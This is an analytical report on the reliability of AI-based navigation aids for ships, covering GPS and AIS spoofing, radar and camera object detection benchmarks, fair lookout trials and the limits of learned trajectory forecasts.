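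The evidence that spoofing caused the grounding is weaker. According to Schuler (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*, the tracking company Windward considers this likely, and another, Pole Star Global, agrees. But these companies work from AIS records and satellite images, and they sell tracking services, which such incidents make more valuable. MSC had not publicly confirmed the cause when Inside GNSS published its article. A false position would explain why the chart was wrong, but not why nobody on the bridge noticed the error from the radar, the depth sounder or the view. Only the bridge recordings and the crew's testimony could show why.

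The collision in Faragher's count is presumably the one between the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* in the Gulf of Oman on 17 June 2025. Interference was heavy in the region at the time, but the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry, citing preliminary information, blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Both explanations could be true, since a false AIS position can lead an officer to misjudge an encounter. Interference in the area doesn't show, though, that either officer relied on a false position.

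Interference became far more intense after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. It disrupted the navigation systems of more than 1,100 commercial ships that day, according to a Windward count reported by CNN in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). Some ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 affected vessels up to 3 March, with each event typically lasting three to four hours. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (The National, 2026) cites an expert who told a UK parliamentary hearing that by June jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz.

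None of these figures is a count of accidents. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reports that naval analysts expected the risk of collision to rise, partly because ships were crowding into anchorages to wait. But missiles and drones were hitting ships in the same waters, and traffic through the strait fell almost to nothing. A low number of collisions there would therefore be weak evidence of how well crews cope with interference in normal traffic.

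A much smaller event off California is more relevant to ordinary shipping. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach reported GPS outages within an hour. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, found AIS tracks with sudden jumps, including one from a container ship whose reported speed exceeded 100 knots. Another ship's AIS went silent for nearly an hour. The port's safety committee recorded a GPS test as the likely cause. All the ships arrived safely in clear weather, but several had been close together in the traffic lanes.

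### A collision that becomes a near miss

Large jumps are at least easy to see. A small, steady error can be more dangerous for a system that calculates risk. Take the earlier crossing, in which own ship heads north and another ship, 4 nautical miles east and 4 north, heads west, both at 15 knots, and they collide in 16 minutes. Now suppose that the other ship's AIS position is 0.3 miles too far east. Its relative position appears to be (4.3, 4), and the relative velocity is still (−15, −15), so

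$$\mathrm{TCPA} = \frac{4.3 \times 15 + 4 \times 15}{450}\ \text{h} \approx 16.6\ \text{min}, \qquad \mathrm{CPA} = |(0.15,\,-0.15)| \approx 0.2\ \text{miles}$$

The computed collision has become a near miss, with the other ship passing behind own ship at a distance of 0.2 miles. The spoofer can also do this without a sudden jump in position, by shifting the other ship's position slowly east so that it seems to make 14 knots instead of 15. The computed closest point of approach (CPA) is then also about 0.2 miles.

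An alarm with a CPA limit of 1 mile would still sound at a CPA of 0.2 miles. In this crossing, an eastward error of *e* miles gives a computed CPA of *e*/√2, so the error would have to be just over 1.4 miles, or 2.6 kilometres, to prevent the alarm.

Raymaker and colleagues' method would not flag that error, which is well below the 5-kilometre limit. The method also needs 30 minutes of bad data, and these ships collide in 16 minutes. It is meant for mapping interference across the world, and a runtime monitor on the bridge would need much tighter limits and would have to act within a few minutes.

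Radar makes this possible because it measures the other ship's range and bearing directly. According to the insurer Gard, AIS calculates collision risk from both ships' own data, while radar plotting follows the other ship's motion relative to one's own. In the example, radar shows the other ship 5.66 miles away on a bearing of 045 degrees, but its AIS position is 5.87 miles away on 047 degrees. IMO's standard allows a radar error of 0.06 miles in range on a 6-mile scale and one degree in bearing. The disagreement is therefore too large to be ordinary radar error.

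An officer could also detect the error by taking compass bearings of the other ship. Its true bearing stays at 045 degrees until the collision, but the bearing of its AIS symbol moves from 047 to 049 degrees after eight minutes and to 052 after twelve, which would normally suggest that the ships will pass clear.

The pattern of disagreement can even show whose position is false:

| What is false | What the officer would see |
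|---|---|
| One other ship's position | That ship's AIS symbol is away from its radar echo, and the other ships match |
| Own ship's position | Every AIS symbol is off by the same distance and direction, and the radar coastline does not fit the chart |
| All positions, by the same amount | Symbols and echoes match, but the coastline does not fit the chart |
| All positions, at one false point | The AIS symbols pile up on own ship, and the echoes stay where they were |

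If every ship's position is wrong by the same distance in the same direction, the errors cancel and the computed closest point of approach (CPA) is correct. The collision alarm then still works, but the ship's position on the chart is wrong and it could run on to a reef. A monitor that compared only AIS and radar would miss the error, so it also needs to check against a fixed object such as a headland or a buoy.

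The limits for such a monitor are a compromise. A radar echo comes from whichever part of the hull reflects best, but AIS gives the position of the satellite antenna. On a large ship, the two can be 200 metres apart even when both systems are working properly, and a ship at 15 knots moves another 46 metres between reports. A limit of 400 metres would catch the error of 0.3 miles (556 metres), but not one of 0.1 miles. If the monitor compared 20 ships once a minute and was wrong once in a thousand comparisons, it would still produce about five false alerts in a four-hour watch.

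### Defences and their gaps

Many bridges already have most of what this check requires. Their displays split a merged symbol when radar and AIS disagree, so requiring an alert as well would be a small change. The grounding in the eastern Mediterranean suggests that the alert should be a single message, such as "satellite position unreliable", rather than a separate alarm from every connected device. Splash247's *Most maritime AI failures will be data failures, not algorithmic* similarly recommends that learned systems compare AIS with radar and cameras and show the operator when confidence has fallen.

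Other defences protect the receiver. Belcher, marine director of the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO, recommends several receivers that each use two frequencies, and antennas that adapt to interference. Such an antenna combines the signals from several elements so that it picks up almost nothing from the jammer's direction. The satellites are spread across the sky, so it can usually still receive enough of them. PortNews reports that the Japanese classification society ClassNK revised its guidelines in October 2026 to cover ships with equipment that detects jamming and spoofing and warns the crew.

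A ship could also find its position without navigation satellites. The UK is urging IMO to approve eLoran, which uses powerful low-frequency transmitters on land, and Kassas proposes using the signals of communications satellites. Both would make common-cause failure less likely because they don't use the signals that jammers usually attack. Mariners can already fix their position by radar, by eye, by the stars and by dead reckoning, and on 1 October the MCA advised them to practise these methods.

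AIS cannot confirm who sent a report, so anyone with a transmitter can report a ship that does not exist. With digital signatures, a transponder would use a secret key to compute a code from each message, and other ships would check the code with a matching public key. This would stop a stranger from impersonating a tanker. It would not help with satellite spoofing, because a ship with a false position would still put a valid signature on it. A typical signature is also 512 bits, three times as long as the position report, and the AIS channels are already crowded.

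The new VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) keeps the AIS functions and adds channels that can carry much more data. These channels could carry signatures, route plans or warnings of interference. According to ABS's *Brief* (2026), amendments to SOLAS will allow ships to carry VDES as an alternative to AIS from 1 January 2028. The amendments do not require VDES, however, so ships with AIS will be common for years. A VDES set that takes its position from a spoofed receiver will also broadcast the false position.

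### A test with false positions

Owners who favour learned aids can reasonably argue that interference strengthens the case for cameras, because a camera shows where a ship actually is. That argument doesn't apply to avoidance advice that depends on AIS. Interference also complicates an inexpensive study that could test the owners' safety claims by comparing passing distances in AIS archives. An error of 0.3 miles can change whether an encounter counts as close, so researchers would have to exclude the affected periods or check them against radar.

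Safety engineers can treat reliable satellite data as part of the operational design domain and require the system to limit or stop its advice when it loses that data. This is sound in principle, but it works only if the monitor detects small errors as well as absurd ones. It also means a ship in the Gulf or the Baltic may lose its advice just when the officer has the most to do.

The case for binding standards is stronger here than for boat detectors, because a position error of 0.3 miles is the same for every supplier and regulators don't have to agree what a typical boat looks like. The IMO already has standards for radar and AIS displays, so it could add a requirement to detect such errors without first deciding how to regulate AI.

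Running the same test on different systems would show how much of this is necessary. A laboratory could replay recorded encounters through complete bridge systems and add known errors to the data: sudden jumps in position, slow drifts, a ship that doesn't exist, a false position for the ship itself, and a total loss of signal. A sea trial could do the same by feeding simulated satellite signals into the receivers by cable, so that no other ship was affected. The testers would measure how long each system took to give a warning, what it advised until then, and how many false warnings it gave on unaltered data. In the crossing example, a warning after four minutes would leave the officer twelve minutes to act. If most systems on the market gave a warning that early, with few false warnings, engineers could reasonably rely on monitors and safety cases. If many continued to show a comfortable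 passing distance until the collision, regulators should make the test a condition of type approval before ships rely on the advice.

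## Whether cameras and radar models find what matters

Satellite interference makes cameras more valuable only if their software can detect the craft that AIS leaves out. Most of those craft are small, and learned detectors perform worst on small objects.

### From a picture to a track

To turn a picture into information an officer can use, software must detect an object, estimate its distance, match it with radar, AIS or chart data, and track it from one picture to the next.

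In detection, a neural network draws a box around each object and gives the box a confidence between 0 and 1. The screen shows only boxes above a threshold that the supplier chooses. Low sun can saturate part of the picture, so that a boat in the glare has no outline, and spray on the lens can hide a boat completely. *Studie zur Bewertung von Algorithmen für nautische Anwendungen* (Koch, Stach and colleagues, 2024), a German study of detection software, points out that even a 4K camera shows a ship on the horizon as only a few pixels. Near a port, that strip of the picture also contains cranes and vehicles that resemble ships. At night, a colour camera records little except lights. A thermal camera records heat and works in the dark, but a cold, wet hull may be almost the same temperature as the sea.

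Radar works in the dark too, but small wooden and plastic craft reflect little of its energy. *Electronic Lookout Technical Requirements* (Jokela and Kauvo, 2023) quotes IMO's radar standard, under which a radar should detect a 10-metre boat without a reflector at 3.4 nautical miles. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a kayak that reflected a tenth as much as that boat would have to come within 1.9 miles to return as strong an echo. Echoes from waves are also strongest at short range. A learned model that works on raw radar data can use the shape of a faint echo and its persistence over several scans, which a simple threshold discards. The Texas A&M prototype uses raw radar data, but only to identify stationary objects, which are much easier to identify than kayaks.

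A single camera cannot measure distance directly. Software can estimate it from how far below the horizontal an object's waterline appears. For a camera at height *h* and a waterline at angle *θ*, the distance on a flat sea is

$$d = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

From a camera 30 metres up, the waterline of a boat one nautical mile away lies 0.93 degrees below the horizontal. If the ship pitches by 0.1 degrees either way and the software does not correct for it, the estimated distance becomes 0.90 or 1.12 miles. For a boat 3 miles away, the same error gives 2.3 or 4.4 miles. A motion sensor helps, but Koch and colleagues found one in the descriptions of only 11 of 26 products. The camera supplier Sea.AI expects adding radar to improve distance estimates, according to its announcement *Enhancing Situational Awareness with ProteusCore™*. Cameras are much better at measuring bearings, so even a system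 that badly misjudges distance can show the steady bearing of a boat on a collision course.

The matching software combines the camera's bearing with the radar's range. If a kayak is a mile from the ship and 30 metres to one side of a buoy, the two are less than one degree apart, which is within the bearing error that the IMO allows for radar. The software could pair the kayak in the picture with the buoy's echo and show the officer a single symbol marked as a buoy.

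Tracking then removes objects that appear only briefly. A typical rule might start a track when the detector finds something in at least three of five pictures. If the detector mistakes a wave crest for an object in 5 per cent of pictures, independently each time, the rule starts a false track only about 0.1 per cent of the time. A boat detected in 90 per cent of pictures gets a track 99 per cent of the time, but a low boat often hidden by the swell and detected in only 30 per cent gets one just 16 per cent of the time. The rule therefore also removes some of the craft that are most important to show.

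Losses accumulate over the four steps. If each step succeeds for 95 per cent of boats, independently of the others, the officer sees a correct track for only 81 per cent of boats.

### A tanker and a kayak count the same

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision. They count a detector's box as correct if it overlaps enough with a box that a person drew. They measure the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. As they lower the detector's confidence threshold, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for a given minimum IoU. A common version averages this over ten minimum IoU values, from 0.50 to 0.95, and over the object classes.

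This measure penalizes small objects heavily for position errors that hardly matter at sea, since an officer would still look in the right place. If the software's box around a buoy 8 pixels wide and 19 high is two pixels too far to the left, the IoU is 0.6, and the detection counts as a miss at seven of the ten limits. The same error on a ship 100 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.96.

The score is also too high because it doesn't account for danger. In an image from a camera with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view, a 250-metre tanker 10 nautical miles away is about 50 pixels wide, and a 5-metre kayak seen side-on a quarter of a mile away is about 40. A ship making 15 knots would reach the kayak in one minute but would take at least 20 minutes to reach the tanker, even if the tanker was also making 15 knots. Detecting either one raises the score by the same amount. If a test set has 95 distant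 tankers and 5 near kayaks in one class called "vessel", a detector that finds every tanker but no kayaks still has a recall of 95 per cent.

Some researchers score small objects separately, usually those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. This does not solve the problem, because the tanker and the kayak would both count as small. A more sensible score would count an object as found only if the system reports it while the ship still has time to avoid it, as in the earlier safety case with its one-mile limit.

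### The 2026 contests

The best public comparison of detection software comes from an annual workshop. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports five contests that closed in March 2026, none of which used radar.

| Contest | Task | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal detection | Put boxes around vessels and navigational objects | Average precision 0.49, or 0.83 at the loosest IoU limit |
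| Buoys and charts | Find buoys and match each to its chart symbol | Precision 92%, recall 69% |
| Whole scene | Outline water, sky, fixed obstacles and eight kinds of floating object | 95.8 out of 100 for water, sky and fixed obstacles; 37.7 for floating objects |
| Small computer | Find obstacles in at least 30 pictures a second | Precision 63%, recall 70% |
| Day and night | Combine colour, thermal and laser data | IoU for moving obstacles 79% by day, 35% at night |

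Software now recognises water and sky very well, which can hide how it performs on boats. In the small-computer contest, the winning software had an average IoU of 93.8 per cent for water, sky and obstacles, but it missed three in ten obstacles, and more than a third of the obstacles it reported were not there. It also scored slightly below the 2025 winner. In the whole-scene contest, the smallest objects were the most numerous, and the software missed them most often.

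The winning thermal entry is too slow to use on a ship's bridge in its present form. It combines six models and takes two to three minutes to process a picture on a powerful data-centre chip, in which time a ship at 15 knots covers at least half a mile. However, the third-placed team scored 0.47 and processed about 1.5 pictures a second on an ordinary graphics card, so most of the accuracy is available at a workable speed. That team's largest gain, 0.027, came from correcting inconsistent labels for wind turbines. This exceeded the gap between first and third place, which supports the safety engineers' insistence on checking labels.

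These scores probably overstate how well the models would work in new waters. The winner of the thermal contest also trained on the test pictures, using its own predictions as labels. The rules evidently allowed this, but a supplier cannot train a model in advance on the boats a ship will meet. The winner of the buoy contest scored 0.885 on the public validation pictures but 0.765 on the private test.

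Only the day-and-night contest deliberately tested a large change of conditions. The runner-up's IoU for moving obstacles fell from 70 per cent by day to 7 per cent at night, although thermal and laser data were available in both. Adding sensors isn't enough if the software has not learned when to rely on each one.

Koch and colleagues tested unfamiliar pictures more directly, using YOLOv7, a fast and widely used detector that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs. They ran it on pictures from Singapore and the Finnish port of Turku, then trained it further on pictures from each place. Average precision below is out of 100.

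| Test pictures | Before local training | After local training |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, all ships | 28.8 | 41.0 |
| Singapore, small ships | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| Turku, all ships | 11.9 | 31.9 |
| Turku, small ships | 3.4 | 17.6 |

Newer detectors score higher, but two findings matter more than the exact scores. Training on local data helped a great deal, and small ships remained far harder to detect than large ones. A supplier that has tested its detector only in Singapore should expect worse results in Turku. Neither the work by Koch and colleagues nor the workshop covers how a detector trained for one coast performs on another, although most merchant voyages involve such a move.

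### Four false alarms an hour

How far an officer can trust an alert also depends on how many objects there are to find. Suppose a detector has a recall of 95 per cent and gives four false alarms an hour. If *n* real objects come within range each hour, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95\,n}{0.95\,n + 4}$$

In a busy strait with 80 real objects an hour, the detector finds 76 and adds four false ones. Its precision is 95 per cent, so the officer can believe nearly everything on the screen. In the open ocean, with one real object every five hours, the same software finds an average of 0.19 an hour and still adds four false ones. Its precision falls to 4.5 per cent, or about 21 false alarms for each real object it finds.

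To make half its ocean alerts real, the supplier would have to cut false alarms to about one every five hours, and to make 95 per cent real, to one every 100 hours. The false-alarm rate will not be exactly the same at sea as in crowded water, since the open ocean has no cranes or shore lights but often has bigger waves. Even so, a precision figure from crowded water, such as the route of the Lloyd's Register trial, would be a poor guide to an ocean crossing. If suppliers disclosed false alarms per hour instead, owners could work out the precision for their own routes.

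A supplier can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence threshold, but the detector then misses more boats. Accepting some extra misses could be safer in the open ocean, where nearly every alert is false, but probably not in a strait full of small craft.

### Two ferries off Helsinki

Jokela and Kauvo of VTT, Finland's state research centre, have tried to specify what a camera system would have to do to serve as a lookout, and they list 46 requirements. The system should detect a ship of more than 5,000 gross tonnage at 11 nautical miles (20.4 kilometres) and a 10-metre boat at 3.4 nautical miles. It should detect each object 80 per cent of the time, a figure they take from the radar standard.

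Some of the requirements are based on tests at the Harmaja pilot station, outside Helsinki, between 24 February and 23 March 2023. Three zoom cameras on shore recorded passing ships, and a detector trained on vessels analysed the video. On a clear day with almost no wind, it found the ferry *MyStar* at 19 kilometres in video from all three cameras. In one camera's picture, the ferry's bounding box measured 7 by 11 pixels. The detector also found the *Viking XPRS* at 20 kilometres.

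Jokela and Kauvo go too far in concluding that current cameras can meet the requirements, although finding a ship in so few pixels is impressive. Both distances are slightly short of 20.4 kilometres. The ferries are also seven and ten times larger than the smallest ships in that category, and a successful detection does not show that the detector would find them 80 per cent of the time. Its confidence in the *MyStar* was only 0.38. A system that displayed every object at that confidence might also display many waves. Jokela and Kauvo give no false-alarm rate, and none of their requirements limits false alarms.

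Small boats would be much harder. At the required minimum of 70 pixels per degree, a boat 10 metres long and 2 metres high, seen side-on from 3.4 miles, is about 6 pixels long and just over 1 pixel high. That is far smaller than either ferry appeared, so the supplier would need a much stronger zoom. A camera zoomed in that far covers only a narrow part of the required 120-degree view, so it would have to sweep back and forth or work alongside several others.

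The requirements apply only in winds up to Beaufort 3, a gentle breeze, and in light no dimmer than at sunset. Jokela and Kauvo call this a first step and recommend the system as an aid to the officer in good weather offshore, where it is least needed.

### A market survey without test results

Germany's maritime and hydrographic agency, BSH, looked at what suppliers were selling. In *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, Schmid, Portier and Herrmann (2024) draw on a survey by Koch and colleagues of 26 products, of which 25 used daylight cameras and 11 had night vision. Schmid and colleagues count 15 with learned object detection, but they appear to have misread their source. Koch and colleagues found that all 26 detect ships and that at least 15 do so mainly with daylight cameras.

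The counts come from suppliers' own descriptions. BSH found no independent comparison of the products on the market, so an owner could learn which sensors a product had but not how many boats it missed.

BSH also tested equipment at sea in the German Bight in autumn 2023 and spring 2024. In one test, the crew had to find a buoy at night on a thermal display without object detection. According to BSH, the buoy was hard to make out even for someone who concentrated on the screen the whole time. The agency concluded that object detection would help commercial ships. That is likely, but its pictures are weak evidence because they show a barely visible buoy on the system without detection and an easily visible ship on the system with it. A fair comparison would use the same buoy for both systems.

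In the trials, waves, rain and spray hid or weakened the small lights that mark a person overboard, sometimes leaving them visible for only a split second. Software that processes one picture a second could miss such a flash, and a tracker that needs three sightings in five pictures could discard it.

IMO has had a standard for night-vision equipment on high-speed craft since 2000. As Schmid and colleagues explain, crews should be able to detect unlit boats, floating logs, oil drums, containers, buoys and whales under this standard, but neither it nor the equivalent ISO standard covers detection by machine learning. BSH expects IMO to discuss later what average precision or intersection over union (IoU) would be acceptable. Neither measure would make a good pass mark, because a detector could score highly and still miss kayaks.

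### Hazards without a category

Even a perfect boat detector may have no category for a diver's flag. The flag means that people may be under the water nearby, so the officer needs to know its meaning as well as its position. Vision-language models might help, because they are trained on large amounts of images and text and can describe a scene in words.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 harbour scenes from the camera of a 5-metre experimental ferry. Ten showed a diver's flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. The fires and signs were added to real pictures. Software drew as many as 15 numbered tracks across the water in each picture. Each model had to describe the hazard, explain why it mattered, suggest an action, and choose a track or stop the boat. Each model was tested on each scene three times.

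Another language model, a version of GPT-5, marked the descriptions against answers written by people. Half the mark was for the hazard, a quarter for its implications and a quarter for the action. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 out of 1 and took 5.7 seconds on average, while GPT-5 on its slowest setting scored 0.87 and took 59 seconds. A ship at 15 knots moves 44 metres in the shorter time and 457 metres in the longer, so the small gain would rarely be worth the wait. OpenAI's models did best overall, but an OpenAI model also did the marking and may have been biased towards answers in a style like its own.

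The models' results varied widely between hazards, which the averages don't show. The worst quarter of all answers included 64 per cent of those about diver's flags and 30 per cent of those about people in the water, but only 1 per cent of those about fires. The models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy. Some still gave sensible-sounding advice, such as to slow down and keep clear, without recognising the hazard, and an officer could easily mistake that for real understanding.

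Choosing a track was harder for the models than describing the scene. At least 11 people marked the acceptable tracks in each picture. The best model, using a vote over three attempts, chose a track that most of these people accepted in 68 per cent of scenes. Always taking the track furthest to starboard succeeded in 50 per cent, and always stopping in 45 per cent. With only 40 scenes, the model's true rate could be from 52 to 80 per cent. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well be faster and better at recognising flags.

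A ship also needs a way to decide when to consult such a slow model. Christensen and colleagues tested a faster monitor that compares a one-sentence description of each picture with descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. It flagged all ten artificial hazards and about 4 per cent of 100 ordinary pictures. At one picture every two seconds, 4 per cent is 72 false alerts an hour, although similar pictures would tend to trigger them in bursts. In the five runs on the water, staff raised the alert by hand, so nobody has yet shown that the monitor and the model work together at sea.

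On a crewed ship, the most promising use is for the language model to suggest what an object could be when the detector marks it but cannot classify it. The officer would be looking through binoculars at the same time, so a wrong suggestion would do limited harm and the ship would not depend on an answer within seconds.

### A fair test against a lookout

None of this shows whether a camera is better or worse than a person, because people miss boats too. In Maritime Magazines' *Safety @ Sea*, Andy Telling of Zelim says coastguards assume a 20 per cent chance of spotting someone in one search pass. Zelim sells person-overboard equipment, and the figure is for people in the water, not boats, but it is still a good reason not to compare software with a lookout who never misses anything.

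A fair test needs an independent list of the objects present, which the Lloyd's Register trial lacked. The organisers could put out an unlit buoy, a grey inflatable, a wooden boat and a kayak with a dummy in it, each carrying a position recorder, and have the ship pass at a safe distance. BSH has some of the necessary experience. *BSH - Trials in the dark* (Tiedt, 2026) describes its plans for night tests with unlit objects off Heligoland in late March 2026. In December 2024, BSH also agreed with the German sea rescue service to test sensors on swimmers. According to marineforum, swimmers often fill so few pixels that a system cannot reliably tell them from interference.

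In the test, an ordinary lookout would stand a normal watch, including the hours before dawn, and press a button when they saw something. The camera system would run on the same bridge with its screen covered, so that both faced the same objects in the same weather. Objects should appear rarely and at random, with none on some watches. If one appeared every ten minutes, the lookout would stay unusually alert and the system's precision would look much too high. The supplier would have to freeze the software and its confidence threshold beforehand, and the test should take place off a coast absent from the training data.

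For each object, the organisers would record whether the lookout and the system each reported it at least a mile away, and at what distance. They would also count false reports per hour. On other watches, the lookout would use the system's screen, because a system that finds more boats on its own may still add little if the lookout finds the same ones, or may make things worse by drawing the lookout's eyes away from the window.

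Suppose the ship passes 100 objects. The lookout and the system both find 70 and both miss 10. The system alone finds another 15, and the lookout alone finds 5. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence that the system finds more. Twenty disagreements would be too few to compare them separately for kayaks, at night or in rough seas. A company that wanted to replace the night lookout would need most of its 100 encounters at night.

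It would also have to test the lookout's other duties, including listening and noticing ships in distress, shipwrecked people and debris. Some watches should therefore include a fog signal, a distress flare and a floating log. If the system finds more kayaks than the lookout but misses the flare and the fog signal, the ship should have both the system and a lookout.

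## Whether predictions hold in the encounters that matter

Once a system has found another ship, the officer needs to know where that ship will go. Unlike the CPA formula, learned forecasts can include turns. They are often accurate on average, but most of the tracks in that average belong to ships sailing straight ahead with no other vessels nearby.

### From an archive to a forecast

Developers start by cleaning the data. In *Protocol before progress*, Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026) took 652 million position reports from Danish waters in May 2026. They removed reports with invalid identities or positions, started a new track wherever a ship had sent no reports for more than 30 minutes, and deleted the near-identical positions that moored ships send. About 180 million reports remained, in 397,000 tracks. Cleaning also tends to remove the impossible positions that spoofing produces, but a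 system on the bridge will still receive them.

Ships report at irregular intervals, so developers resample each track by estimating the ship's position at regular times. *EnvShip* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses 20-second steps. It also centres the map on the ship and rotates it to the ship's heading, so that a turn off Norway looks like the same turn off Denmark. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had's forecasting tests use ten-minute steps, following an older model. A ship at 15 knots covers 2.5 nautical miles in that time, and could turn to avoid another ship and return to its course between two points, leaving almost no trace in the training data.

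Developers cut the tracks into examples, such as ten minutes of past positions and the ten minutes that followed, and train a network to predict the second part from the first. Early models were mostly recurrent networks, which process the positions in order and keep a running summary. A transformer compares all the positions at once and learns how much weight to give each. *TrAISformer* (2021), which became a standard example, divides latitude, longitude, speed and course into small bins and predicts the next bins much as a chatbot predicts the next word. It then adds the prediction to the track and repeats.

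Many models predict a single path, while others predict a range, either by generating many possible paths or by learning the limits of the range directly. *Probabilistic Ship Trajectory Forecasting using Transformer Models on AIS Data* uses the second method. Its training penalises errors above and below each limit unequally, so that the limits enclose about 95 per cent of the true values. But the limits are learned separately for the two map coordinates, so a ship could be inside both sets as little as 90 per cent of the time. The model also receives a map of where ships usually go, which can show a bend in the channel before the ship starts to turn.

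### How far off the best forecasts are

Results from different waters are hard to compare because researchers choose different ships, time steps and horizons. The table gives the best single forecasts from Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, Ma and colleagues, and two other teams. Rastin, Donandt and Söffker (2025), in *Reliability comparison of vessel trajectory prediction models via Probability of Detection*, studied ships going up the Rhine, and Jurkus, Venskus and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Maritime Safety*, studied the Baltic around Bornholm.

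| Waters | Time ahead | Average error at that time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhine | 5 minutes | 28 metres | Rastin and colleagues |
| Denmark | 10 minutes | 210 metres | Ma and colleagues |
| Baltic, near Bornholm | 20 minutes | 730 metres | Jurkus and colleagues |
| Denmark | 1 hour | 1.5 kilometres | Ma and colleagues |
| United States | 1 hour | 2.6 kilometres | Ma and colleagues |
| Denmark | 3 hours | 7.8 kilometres | Raisi and Nazarzehi Had |
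| Texas coast | 3 hours | 8.0 kilometres | Raisi and Nazarzehi Had |

Learned models improve on a straight-line forecast, which continues each ship's course and speed, much more over hours than over minutes. Three hours ahead in Danish waters, the straight-line forecast is off by 16.5 kilometres, about twice the error of the best learned model. Ten minutes ahead, it is off by 232 metres and the best learned model by 210. In Norwegian waters, Ma and colleagues found that the straight-line forecast beat every model trained there. A port planning its arrivals therefore has more to gain from these models than an officer with ten minutes to avoid a collision.

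Some published figures look far better than these. *TrAISformer* originally reported an error of 0.89 kilometres at one hour, but it made 16 guesses for each track and counted only the closest. An officer can't pick the closest guess without already knowing where the ship will go. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had rebuilt the model and got an error of 1.05 kilometres when they counted the best of 16 guesses, but 2.23 with a single forecast. They also added random noise to straight-line forecasts and took the best of 16. This reduced the error from 3.56 to 2.21 kilometres, although the straight-line method has no learned model of how ships move.

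Testing a model on ships that were in its training data also makes it look more accurate. Doing so lowered the rebuilt model's measured error by about a quarter. The lower figure may be fair for a ferry, since a supplier could also train on its past crossings, but it is misleading for a ship on its first visit.

Predictions can be much less accurate in waters the model was not trained on. When Raisi and Nazarzehi Had trained the same model on the eastern part of their Danish area and tested it on the western part, its one-hour error rose to 15 kilometres, five times the error of a straight-line prediction. The model had a separate bin for each small band of longitude and had not been trained on the western ones. A smaller model that measured positions relative to the ship had an error of 5.9 kilometres, still almost twice the straight-line error.

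Such a collapse is avoidable. Ma and colleagues trained a model in Denmark and tested it in the United States, where its average error over ten minutes rose from 87 to 102 metres. The error of a straight-line prediction rose from 92 to 107 metres, so most of the increase probably came from harder traffic, and the model kept its small advantage. A classification society should ask how a model represents position before accepting that it will work on another coast.

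### How an average hides a turn

Suppose that 98 per cent of tracks run straight, and a model forecasts them with an error of 0.1 nautical miles. The other 2 per cent turn, and their error is 1.5 miles. The average error is

$$0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 1.5 \approx 0.13\ \text{miles}$$

The error for a turning ship is larger than the 1-mile CPA limit an officer might set, even though the average error looks excellent. A developer could improve the average to 0.11 miles by reducing the error on straight tracks to 0.06 miles and letting the error on turns grow to 2.5 miles, but the new model would be more dangerous despite ranking higher.

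Real results show a similar pattern. Ma and colleagues sorted their Danish test tracks by how much the ships turned, and measured the average error over ten minutes in metres:

| Forecast | Nearly straight | Some turning | Most turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 27 | 99 | 383 |
| Learned, from the ship's own track | 37 | 94 | 308 |
| Learned, with coastline and nearby ships | 43 | 98 | 276 |

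The model with the most information reduced the error on turning ships by 28 per cent, but it was clearly worse than a straight-line prediction for ships that barely turned. *EnvShip*'s overall average is weak evidence about encounters, because 79.5 per cent of the Danish test examples had no other ship within 3 kilometres.

Rastin and colleagues sorted their results on the Rhine by type of encounter. Their best model was wrong by an average of 25 metres after five minutes when the ship met oncoming traffic, 43 when it overtook another ship, and 65 when another ship overtook it. Oncoming traffic made up nine-tenths of the test, so the overall average of about 28 metres understates the error when ships overtake. The model designed to take account of surrounding ships did worst overall. With few overtakings in the training data, the extra information may have made its predictions worse.

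One remedy is to train on more turns. *CRHT* (2026), which also uses traffic in the Danish straits, groups tracks by type of movement and draws examples from every group, so that straight tracks do not dominate. This should help predict turns at bends in a channel, which many ships make, but it can do little for a turn that depends on a decision the other officer has not yet made.

Even the size of an error on a turn is an imperfect guide to danger. A ship 500 metres further along its track than forecast may pass safely ahead of the officer's own ship or collide with it, depending on where the officer's ship is. In simulated road driving, *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that a car's planned paths lay a median of 1.2 metres from the human driver's path in runs that ended in a collision, but 2.0 metres in runs that succeeded.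 Those were plans for the car itself, not forecasts of other traffic, but they show why a test at sea should measure passing distances as well as errors in position.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A more basic problem is that the archives record ships that responded to each other. In the earlier crossing, a northbound ship and a westbound ship will collide in 16 minutes unless one of them acts. The northbound ship must give way because the other is on its starboard side. In the archives, northbound ships in this position nearly always turn, and the westbound ships carry on.

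A model trained on those records may correctly forecast that two ships in these positions will pass a mile apart. But if avoidance software on the northbound ship uses that forecast to justify holding course, the ship doesn't make the turn that the forecast depended on. The ships then collide, even though the model described the records perfectly.

In symbols, the archives support an estimate of the first of these probabilities, but the software needs the second:

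$$p(y \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(u))$$

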